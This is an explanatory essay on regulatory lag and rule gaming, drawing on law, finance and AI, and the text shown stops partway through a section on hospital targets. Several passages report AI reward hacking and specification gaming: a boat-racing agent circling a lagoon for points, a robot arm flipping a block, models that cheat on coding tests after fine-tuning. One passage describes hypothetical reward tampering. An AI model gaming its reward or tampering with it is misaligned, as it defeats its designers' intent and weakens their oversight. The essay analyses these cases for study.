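# Regulatory lag and the gaming of explicit rules by those who adapt to them

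## Rules, their purposes and the parties that adapt to them

Regulatory lag is the time between a change in a regulated activity and when a suitable rule takes effect. Gaming means meeting the terms of a rule or measure while defeating its purpose. Both problems grow when the parties subject to a rule can learn. If a rule is clear enough for them to follow, they can also search it for gaps. A bank can restructure a loan, a carmaker can study the emissions test, and an AI system in training can try a great many actions and keep whatever scores best.

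A regulator, in the broad sense, is anyone who writes, tests or enforces a rule, such as a ministry, a tax office or a developer who sets the reward for an AI model. The regulated party is the person, firm or AI system the rule applies to.

### The park rule

The standard example in legal philosophy is H.L.A. Hart's rule against taking a vehicle into a public park, from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that a general word such as "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases, where somebody has to take responsibility for deciding. Hart was arguing against the American legal realists. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, explains that Hart thought the realists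 had focused so much on difficult appeals that they underrated how often a rule settles the matter.

Hart's rule against vehicles in the park does not state its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that the council might care about pedestrian safety, clean air or quiet. More realistically, the purpose is some weighted mixture of these and other things, which nobody could write out in full. The rule refers instead to vehicles, a proxy for that purpose that a park keeper can recognise at the gate.

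A rule's proxy can cover too much or too little for its purpose. If the council's only aim is to spare visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive because it also shuts out electric cars, which emit none. If the aim is to stop loud recorded music, the rule is under-inclusive, since anyone may carry in a loudspeaker on foot.

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, argues that rules normally misfit some cases because they are generalisations. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults drive. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, admits bears and pigs. Schauer adds that an official who waives the rule for a guide dog seems to assert less authority than one who stretches it to cover a pig. This makes gaming harder to correct, because gaming exploits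 cases the rule should cover but doesn't, where the official has the weaker claim to intervene.

Enacting a purpose directly, instead of a proxy for it, leaves officials with more to decide. In Schauer's example, a police officer told to ticket everyone who drives above 55 miles an hour only has to establish a speed, whereas one told to "ensure safe driving" has to work out what safety requires of each driver. Lawyers call the first instruction a rule, because it fixes in advance what people may do, and the second a standard, because it leaves that judgement until afterwards. Some driving above 55 is safe and some below it is dangerous, but the limit may still be the better instrument because drivers can follow it and officers can apply it consistently. An officer who waived the limit for every driver who looked careful would be treating it as a rule of thumb. On Schauer's account, it only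 counts as a rule if officials apply it even where it doesn't serve its purpose, which is also what a party gaming the rule relies on them to do.

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the 1958 exchange, denied that anyone could apply a rule's words without consulting its purpose. Against Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park, he imagined patriots who wanted to mount a working military truck there on a pedestal as a war memorial. Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, in which a railway station bans sleeping to keep people from living there, and a passenger waiting for a late train nods off. The passenger is clearly asleep, so the ban's words cover him even though its purpose does not. Schauer also uses the truck against Fuller. The example has force only because a truck is a vehicle; if the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have seen a difficulty. So words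 carry meaning apart from the purpose behind them, and people can game a rule because the two can conflict.

### Three levels of specification

Computer scientists ran into the same gap while training AI systems, and they draw finer distinctions within it. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to arrive within a certain time without it or anything else breaking. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or leaving the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is how the robot behaves in use. In the terms of the park example, the ideal specification is the purpose and the design specification is the proxy.

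The best-known example of a party satisfying a rule without serving its purpose is an AI agent playing a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent learned the game, CoastRunners, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn reward. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress towards the finish. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Researchers still use the example. *A New Definition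 & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) opens with it, using a common name for gaming by an AI system, "reward hacking".

Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which draws this example from a collection of about sixty, attributes this behaviour to the way the designer specified the task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. It also argues that the problem gets worse as algorithms improve, because a very good one may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error that a poorer one would miss. An optimizer is anything that looks for the action that scores best on a given measure. A rule that holds against a weak optimizer can fail against a strong one, even if the rule's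 wording stays the same.

An optimizer can be a machine, a person or an animal. Rudner and Toner mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi that received fish for bringing litter to its handler. It began hiding litter in a corner of its habitat and tearing off small pieces, which earned it more fish. They also give an office example, which is probably more common. Managers who want staff to understand a topic require them to attend an annual training session, and the staff attend but mostly ignore it.

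A loophole is an action that a rule's wording permits but its purpose does not, and it may go unused. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testing environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. When they instead fine-tuned models on examples of cheating, the GPT-OSS family went on to cheat on other coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 family did. How much gaming a regulator sees therefore depends on the regulated party as well as on the rule's wording.

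*The Governance Misspecification Problem* applies the three levels to law. The ideal specification becomes the purpose of a legal rule, the design specification becomes the enacted regime with its proxies, and the revealed specification becomes the regime as officials and courts interpret and enforce it. Governance misspecification occurs when the regime's effects fail to serve the purpose. Tlaie (2024), in *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks*, similarly examines the European Union's AI Act as if it were an advanced AI system. One failure Tlaie considers is that a developer may concentrate on meeting the Act's compliance requirements and neglect actual safety.

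The analogy is useful but limited, because a computer applies a reward function exactly as the designer wrote it, whereas a judge can interpret a statute in light of its purpose. For example, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans access to a computer "without authorization". Read literally, the Act criminalizes sharing a password with a partner or looking at social media at work. American courts settled on narrower definitions, but only after prosecutors had charged several people for breaching a website's terms of service or an employer's computer policy.

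### Breaking a rule and gaming it

The CoastRunners boat broke no rule, unlike a driver who does 70 in a 55 zone. The most familiar terms for this difference are tax law's "evasion" and "avoidance". Tax Policy Associates explains that evasion, which is a crime, means knowing that tax is due and dishonestly not paying it, for example by hiding cash offshore. *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2018 to 2019)*, published by the UK tax authority, HMRC, defines avoidance as trying to operate "within the letter but not the spirit of the law", usually through contrived transactions that serve only to cut the tax bill.

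The boundary between gaming a rule and breaching it is not firm. British law has no single definition of tax avoidance, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) notes that many attempts at it turn out to be unlawful. A scheme may look like gaming when an adviser sells it, and a tribunal may later find that it broke the law.

The distinction still matters to a regulator because stricter enforcement works against breaches but not against conduct that already meets the terms. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System put missiles on an orbital path but brought them down on a target before they completed a circuit. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an object is not "in orbit" until it has gone round at least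 once, so the missiles complied with the treaty. They could also evade the American early-warning system. The Americans extended their warning systems, and in 1979, twelve years after the treaty, the Soviets agreed to ban fractional orbital missiles by name. An amendment of this kind, which closes a known loophole, is called a patch.

### How a good rule goes bad

Some rules are flawed from the start. In 2011 Nevada defined "autonomous vehicle" so loosely that its new law on driverless cars also covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. More careful drafting would have prevented that. But a rule that serves its purpose well at first can still fail later, in three ways.

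Regulatory lag occurs when the world changes but a rule does not. Hart remarked that people continually invent new variants of familiar things. When the council banned vehicles from the park, electric wheelchairs may not have existed and few people flew drones. The park keeper now has to decide whether "vehicle", a word the drafters chose with cars in mind, covers them.

The regulated party may also change its conduct because of the rule. For example, a delivery firm that can no longer drive its vans through the park might build motorised sledges and argue that a sledge is not a vehicle. The park would be as noisy and dangerous as before. This is gaming rather than lag because the firm would not have built the sledges without the ban.

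The regulated party can also change the rule. The firm might persuade the council to define "vehicle" as anything heavier than the firm's own vans, or to let the firm's former manager run enforcement. This is regulatory capture, in which a regulated party shapes a rule or its enforcement for its own benefit. The counterpart in AI is what Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering. Reward functions are stored on computers and preferences are in people's heads, so an AI system that acts in the real world might alter either one. They give the hypothetical example of a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach, which earns it a high reward without giving better directions.

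These failures can reinforce one another. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, the US Congress put a royalty on digital recording equipment because it believed digital tape recorders would soon be in every home. The Act's definition left out recordings on computer hard drives. A federal appeals court later held that the Rio, an early MP3 player, fell outside the Act because it copied music from a hard drive. The judges noted that any manufacturer could now avoid the Act by passing the music through a computer, and that their decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but they followed its plain wording. Regulatory lag had opened a loophole. Faster updating might have closed it, but it would not fix capture, since a captured regulator can quickly change the rules in the wrong direction.

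The classic statements of all three failures date from the 1970s and early 1980s. Edward Kane and David Collingridge wrote on lag, Charles Goodhart on measures that break down under pressure, and George Stigler on capture.

Someone writing such a rule faces these problems in roughly the following order. She first estimates how far the rule will fall behind, then chooses what it should measure and how precisely to state what she wants to protect. Before the rule takes effect, she can search the draft for loopholes, and she has to decide how much of the compliance test to reveal, since a party that knows every item can prepare for each one. Once the rule is in force, she has to tell compliance from gaming and revise the rule after somebody has gamed it. Throughout, she has to keep the regulated party from shaping the rule, because it can press its case at every stage.

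## Estimating how far a rule will fall behind

Before writing a rule, a regulator can estimate its lag from how many months the rule will take to come into effect and how fast the regulated activity will change in the meantime. Past rules are a good guide to the delay, because governments publish the dates of most of the steps in making them. Estimating the speed of change requires a trend and some judgement about whether the trend will last.

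### The stages of lag

A regulator has to notice a change, decide to act, draft a rule, consult the people it affects, put it into effect and start enforcing it. The Volcker Rule, which bars American banks from most trading for their own profit, went through all of these stages. Congress ordered it in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. The count below starts in September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

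| Stage | Event that ended it | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | President Obama proposes the ban, January 2010 | 16 |
| Deciding | The Dodd-Frank Act becomes law, July 2010 | 6 |
| Drafting | Agencies publish a proposed rule, October 2011 | 15 |
| Consulting | The comment period closes, February 2012 | 4 |
| Redrafting | Agencies issue the final rule, December 2013 | 22 |
| Taking effect | Banks have to comply, July 2015 | 19 |
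| Enforcing | The Federal Reserve fines Deutsche Bank, April 2017 | 21 |

The total is 103 months, or more than eight and a half years. That understates the lag, since banks had been trading for themselves on a large scale well before Lehman failed. Public comment, which critics of slow government often blame, took only four months. The five agencies, which all had to agree, then spent 22 months reading the comments and settling on a final text.

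Those agencies had plenty of other work. *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* counts 243 separate rulemakings that the Dodd-Frank Act required of eleven federal agencies, along with 67 studies. A regulator's estimate should therefore allow for the agency's other pending work as well as the rule itself. Margan adds in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* that new technologies often straddle several industries, so agencies first have to settle which of them is responsible. An American agency can move faster on a minor rule that nobody is likely to oppose by publishing the final text straight away. The rule then takes effect unless someone objects within a set number of days.

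The early stages can go much faster when lawmakers are alarmed. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how Trump administration officials changed their position after months of dismissing worries about AI and national security. By 4 June two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had released a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

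A rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, went from outline to discussion draft in about two weeks. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published the outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) on 19 November, and the draft followed in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. The lag can therefore differ between parts of the same bill. Neither bill was law at the start of December 2026, and nor was a third, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, so the time Congress takes to decide adds to the lag in each case.

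Sometimes a new technology needs no new rule. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has argued that people exaggerate how often law trails technology, because general law usually applies to new things too. Stealing an electric scooter is theft, even though the legislators who wrote the law of theft had never seen one. In such cases the drafting lag is zero, and at worst people wait for a court to confirm that the law applies. So a regulator should first check what existing law already covers. Delay matters most where a law names a particular technology, as the Audio Home Recording Act did, or where a new activity does harm that no general law forbids.

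### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The wider pattern is called the pacing problem. Larry Downes's popular formulation, in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), is that technology changes exponentially while legal and social systems change in small steps. Margan uses the term only for excessive lags. Rules usually follow inventions, and regulators often wait on purpose, because a technology that looks important may fail and a rule written too soon may be too strict or too lax.

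This is the main defence of slowness, and it is fairly strong. Waiting produces evidence about which harms are real. Consultation lets people who will have to obey a rule point out its mistakes. It also makes the rule easier to defend, since an American court can strike down a rule if the agency wrongly skipped consultation. But the defence assumes that the technology will settle down while the regulator watches, and Margan doubts that AI will. By the time officials have drafted a rule for one version of a technology, developers may have extended that version or built it into other products.

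In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, explained why there may be no good time to act, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. Later the harm is plain, but people have built businesses and habits around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

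Some firms deliberately exploit the second half of the dilemma. Margan describes companies that enter a market where the law is unclear or unfavorable, grow as fast as they can, and then rely on their users to lobby for a law that suits them. This tactic is sometimes called "Travis's law", after Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber. Such firms benefit from regulatory lag, so they have an incentive to lengthen it.

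Collingridge's own answer was to make mistakes easy to correct. He wanted societies to introduce technologies in small steps, keep the designs flexible and learn quickly from what went wrong. Someone estimating lag therefore needs to know how hard it will be to reverse course afterwards, as well as how many months the lag will last. A two-year lag in regulating a phone app's default privacy settings may do limited harm, since the company can change them overnight, but two years of building houses on a flood plain are much harder to undo.

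### Kane's regulatory cycle

Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if everyone meant to comply. The economist Edward Kane studied banks, which often had good reason not to. He described regulation as a cycle, using Hegel's terms. A regulator imposes a rule (the thesis), the regulated firms avoid it and lobby against it (the antithesis), and the regulator responds with a new rule (the synthesis), which the firms then start to avoid.

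The American limits on deposit interest went through this cycle. Starting in the 1930s, federal rules capped the interest banks could pay savers. The caps did little harm while market rates stayed low, but inflation in the 1970s pushed market rates far above them. Investment firms began to offer money market funds, which worked much like savings accounts but fell outside the caps, and savers moved their money into them. Congress voted in 1980 to phase out the caps over six years, nearly a decade after the first funds appeared.

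*Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (Kane, 1981) explains such episodes by hypothesising that bank managers on average adapt more efficiently than the managers of the several competing agencies that supervise them. When the environment changes faster and becomes less certain, the banks respond sooner and the agencies respond later, so the gap between them widens. A regulator who assumes that her agency will work at its usual speed through a period of rapid change is probably too optimistic.

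Thirty years later, Kane's *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (2011) applied the cycle to the Basel accords, the international agreements on how much capital banks must hold against their loans. Basel I dates from 1988, Basel II from 2004 and Basel III from 2010. According to Kane, banks began avoiding the rules immediately, but new rules came only "after a long delay", often under the pressure of a crisis. In the meantime, banks moved risky loans into off-balance-sheet entities that carried false low-risk labels. Kane adds that avoidance became cheaper over time, because markets in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) grew and the loopholes became better defined. A rule may therefore lose its effect faster in its later years, even if its wording and the underlying technology stay the same.

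The deposit caps also show two sources of lag. Inflation arose independently of the caps, whereas the money market funds were largely a response to them. *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* makes a similar point about the reforms after 2008, arguing that finance evolves in ways that cut the cost of complying with existing rules, which pushes activity beyond the regulator's reach. The reforms are one reason the future financial system will differ from the one they were meant to stabilise.

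The two sources of lag need separate estimates. Outside progress is already under way, so a regulator can project it from past data. There is no such data for firms' response to a new rule, which starts only when they learn what the rule will be, though that may be well before it takes effect. The best available guides are how quickly the same industry got around the last rule and how much it stands to gain by getting around this one. Once the rule is in force, the regulator can compare the firms it covers with similar firms it doesn't. If both groups have changed in the same way, the cause is probably outside progress, but if only the covered firms have changed, they are probably responding to the rule. Faster drafting helps a good deal with outside progress but less with avoidance, because firms look for ways around each new rule.

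A firm's response during a lag can also be useful. A regulator typically bases the price an electricity company may charge on its costs, and leaves that price alone until the next review. Suppose the company finds a way to save $5 million a year. If the regulator immediately cut the price to match, the company would have little reason to look for savings. If the next review is three years away, the company keeps $15 million, and customers then get a lower price. Economists also call this interval regulatory lag, and some regulators build it in deliberately. When Britain privatised its telephone company in 1984, the government fixed a formula for its prices for five years. But a company can also save money by letting its service deteriorate, so the lag only helps if somebody checks quality in the meantime.

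### Turning months into growth

A lag of 18 months may be trivial for a rule about bridges and ruinous for a rule about software. If the regulated quantity doubles every *d* months, then over a lag of *L* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

The exponent *L*/*d* is the number of doublings in the lag. A quantity that doubles every year grows fourfold in two years, and over the 103 months of the Volcker Rule's timetable it would grow about 380-fold. The lengths of the stages add in the exponent, so their growth factors multiply.

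AI is a fast-moving example. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimated that the "time horizon" of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks mostly involve software. At that rate, the time horizon would double five times (18 ÷ 3.6), a 32-fold increase, in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures start. The best public models have reached about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the trend held, they would reach roughly 860 hours, or about five months of full-time work, before those measures began.

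The 18 months are only the last part of the lag. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the total lag from the Mythos announcement that April would be 26 months, and the factor would be about 150.

How far a regulator can trust these numbers depends mostly on the doubling time, because it is in the exponent. In earlier work, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would give a factor of six over 18 months instead of 32. METR also cautioned that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

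*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) gives stronger support for the trend in time horizons than for the horizons themselves. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Still, a 10 per cent error in a doubling time of 3.6 months would put the 18-month growth factor anywhere between about 23 and 47. One kind of systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that shifts every horizon equally doesn't change the growth factor, but if a rule applies above a fixed number of hours, models would reach that threshold about four months earlier or later than expected at the current pace.

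A 32-fold increase in task length also doesn't mean a 32-fold increase in difficulty, let alone danger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The research group Epoch AI found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can readily train models to improve. A regulator concerned with AI in social work, for example, would need a different doubling time, which may not have been measured.

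The formula implies that a regulator can narrow the gap by shortening *L* or trying to lengthen *d*. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act includes a provision of the second kind, which would allow a government body, CAISI, to make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. If such limits stretched the doubling time to 7.2 months, the factor over 18 months would fall from 32 to under 6. But this power might itself be subject to the same 18-month lag.

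### When the measured quantity stops mattering

When the United States controlled exports of powerful computers, it defined them by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence to sell machines above the limit to many countries. Ordinary commercial machines kept overtaking the limit, so the government kept raising it, from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 85,000 around 2000. The limit doubled nearly nine times in that period, or roughly once every 12 months.

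With a doubling time that short, even small delays mattered. In 1997 Congress required the president to give it 180 days' notice before raising the limit for the countries that worried it most. A quantity that doubles yearly grows by a factor of 1.4 in six months, so a limit that matched the market when it was announced would have been almost 30 per cent too low by the time it applied. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days, which would have reduced the shortfall to about 11 per cent.

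The revisions more or less kept pace with the speed of single machines, but the controls failed anyway. In 1994, engineers working for NASA linked ordinary personal computers into a cluster that could split up one large calculation. As the technique spread, a foreign buyer could assemble a powerful system from machines that each fell below the limit, and controls on individual machines became largely pointless. Scientists built clusters because they were cheap, so this was outside progress and not, at first, a response to the controls. No estimate of *d* would have revealed the problem, because the formula only covers growth in the quantity that the rule limits. A regulator also has to ask what else could do the same job, a question that has come up again with AI chips.

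### Drafting early

One remedy for late rules is to write them before the technology arrives. The US Congress tried this with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, when hardly anybody owned a digital tape recorder. Record companies and makers of recording equipment had argued for years over whether people could legally copy music at home, and the Act settled the dispute by allowing copying in return for a royalty on digital equipment. Congress defined the equipment in great detail, but digital tape never caught on, and the Rio ruling made the Act obsolete less than seven years after it passed. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* suggests that, without the exception for computer drives, the royalty might have applied to the Rio and eventually to the iPod.

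Congress made a different mistake in 1998. One section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits anyone from distributing technology made to break the encryption on copyrighted works. Its drafters expected "black boxes," physical gadgets like the ones people used to unscramble cable television without paying, but pirates shared free software instead. This time the wording was broad enough to cover software, and courts applied it to programs and even to web pages that linked to them. The law therefore restricted what people could publish, and defendants argued that it violated their right to free speech. The courts upheld the Act, but its broad wording had led to a constitutional dispute that nobody in Congress had expected.

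The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by what they were for, such as medicine, education or policing, and attached stricter duties to the riskier uses. Its drafters avoided naming particular techniques so that the law would last. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The model behind a chatbot like this can suggest a diagnosis, write a poem and produce computer code, so it belongs to no single risk category. The draft defined AI loosely enough to include such models, but its structure depended on each system having one purpose, and no change of wording would have fixed that. Legislators had to add a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with duties that apply whatever people use the model for and further duties for models above a computing threshold.

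They could do so only because the Act was still unfinished. If the Union had adopted it in the autumn of 2022, it would have needed to reopen a law only a few months old. This is a point in favour of slowness, though luck played a part, since ChatGPT might as easily have appeared just after the final vote. A drafter can rely less on luck if she writes down the assumptions the rule depends on (for instance, that digital tape will sell, or that each AI system has one purpose) and names someone to check them each year.

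The slow process also delayed enforcement. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026, 45 months after ChatGPT appeared. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, models' time horizons would grow more than eightyfold in that time.

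## Choosing what the rule measures

A rule can take effect promptly and still fail because of what it measures. Regulators can rarely measure their goal directly, so they need a proxy that still tracks it after people adapt to being measured. Some proxies stay accurate much longer than others, and economists, psychologists and computer scientists have worked out many of the reasons.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the Lucas critique

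In the early 1970s the Bank of England began to pay more attention to money growth as a guide to inflation. Its economists had estimated how the demand for money varied with incomes and interest rates. Their equations fitted the 1960s well and implied that a given rise in interest rates would slow money growth by a predictable amount. In 1971 the authorities scrapped their ceilings on bank lending and relied more on interest rates. Banks, now free to compete, responded to higher rates by bidding for large deposits, which count as broad money. Broad money grew by about a quarter a year in 1972 and 1973, and the equations no longer fitted.

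Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version most people quote, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Goodhart's remark was narrower and concerned a relationship between two quantities, where the authorities hoped to steer one by moving the other.

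The Bank's next attempt, a scheme that bankers called the corset, is an example of the popular version. From December 1973 it penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by guaranteeing bills that companies sold directly to investors, so credit kept growing outside the official total. When the government abolished the corset in 1980, much of this lending came back onto the banks' books and the money figure jumped by about 5 per cent in a month.

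Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar view of social statistics at almost the same time. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) argues that the more heavily officials rely on an indicator, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it describes. Police in Washington, D.C., under pressure to reduce serious crime, recorded more thefts as worth less than $50, which kept them out of the serious category. A school district in Texarkana, Arkansas, paid a private company according to pupils' test gains, and the company taught the pupils items from the test. Both practices made the figures misleading, and the one in Texarkana also harmed some of the teaching.

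Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a pattern economists estimate under one policy may not hold under another, because people's behaviour depends partly on the policy. He applied this to the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose firms hire more when prices rise because each one mistakes general inflation for extra demand for its own goods. Past data will then show unemployment falling when inflation rises. But if a government keeps inflation high to create jobs, firms have good reason to stop making the mistake, and the government ends up with inflation and no lasting gain in jobs.

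If a proxy and a rule's purpose were correlated before the rule existed, that is weak evidence that they will stay correlated once a penalty depends on the proxy. The regulator has to ask why they are correlated, and whether that reason would still hold if people were trying to change the proxy.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), of which only the last requires anyone to act in bad faith.

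Regressional failure happens whenever someone selects on a noisy score. Suppose a candidate's score is *S* = *V* + *e*, where *V* is true quality, *e* is an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A candidate scores 4. Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half the total, and the candidate's expected quality is 2. In general, for a score of *s*,

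expected *V* = *s* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*e*))

With an error variance of 3, a score of 4 would imply an expected quality of only 1. The highest scorer is still the best choice, so this failure does little harm beyond disappointing the regulator. A more accurate test reduces the gap between score and expected quality.

Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down far outside it. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A regulator who pushes a proxy to values nobody has seen is relying on a relationship she has no data for at those values.

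In the causal variant, the proxy is correlated with the purpose but does not produce it. American pupils who took algebra in eighth grade, at about 13, tended to do better in later mathematics. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg school district in North Carolina therefore moved many more of its middling pupils into early algebra, starting in 2002. Charles Clotfelter, Helen Ladd and Jacob Vigdor, in *The Aftermath of Accelerating Algebra* (2015), found that these pupils scored significantly lower on the end-of-course algebra test and were no more likely, or were less likely, to pass the courses that followed. The earlier correlation probably arose because schools had put their strongest pupils into algebra first.

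Adversarial failure is the kind closest to gaming. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat's tail that residents handed in. According to the historian Michael Vann, officials noticed live rats without tails, and then found people breeding rats for the bounty. Tails had been a reliable sign of dead rats until the government started paying for tails.

### What happens to whatever the measure leaves out

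Most purposes have several parts, and a proxy usually measures the ones that are easiest to count. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides effort between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker try harder at it and, if the tasks compete for the same time, put less effort into the rest.

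Suppose a teacher on a flat salary is willing to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how he divides them between exam skills, which a test measures, and curiosity, which no test does. Suppose also that the benefit to the school is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other, so that each is worthless alone. If he spends 20 hours on each, the benefit is 400. Any bonus for test results, however small, makes an hour of exam practice worth more to him than an hour spent on curiosity, so he spends all his time on exam practice. Even if the bonus gets him to work 50 hours, the benefit falls to zero.

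In a case like this, Holmström and Milgrom prove that the best contract has no bonus. The result is this extreme because the teacher is indifferent between the tasks and the school needs both. A teacher who cared about curiosity would shift fewer hours away from teaching it. But a milder version of the result applies widely. The less accurately a regulator can measure one of her goals, the weaker the incentives she should attach to competing goals that she can measure well.

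In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a principal who cares about *L* features of the world and an optimizer whose proxy includes only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. More of any feature is better for the principal, and every feature uses some of a shared, limited resource. The optimizer can alter all the features and continues until it can raise the proxy no further. Under these assumptions, it drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resource left there could be used to increase a feature the proxy includes.

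Optimizing an incomplete proxy can look like success for some time. Suppose 12 units of a resource are split among three features, and the principal's utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. The proxy rewards only the first two features.

| Split of the 12 units | Proxy (first two features) | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 8 | 6.0 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 12 | 4.9 |

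The first half of the improvement in the proxy helps the principal, but the second half leaves her worse off than she was at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. They show that the principal can do better by updating the proxy along the way, though a regulator's lag limits how quickly she can do this.

In practice, the assumption to check is that measured and omitted features compete for the same resources. If an omitted feature uses no resources, or improves along with a measured one, the optimizer gains nothing by cutting it. For instance, a speed limit doesn't measure noise, but slower cars are generally quieter.

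### Hospital and school targets

At the Bristol Eye Hospital around 2000, waiting-time targets covered new patients' first appointments but not follow-ups. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that the hospital met the targets by cancelling or delaying about 1,000 follow-up appointments a month, and that about 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result. Both kinds of appointment required the same doctors' time, as in the multitask model.

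Bevan and Hood also examined English ambulance services, which had to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In the early 2000s the government published a star rating for each service, and managers of failing ones risked losing their jobs. Most services soon reported meeting the target. Inspectors then found that about a third of them had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes. Services also differed in which calls they classed as life-threatening, with the share ranging from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

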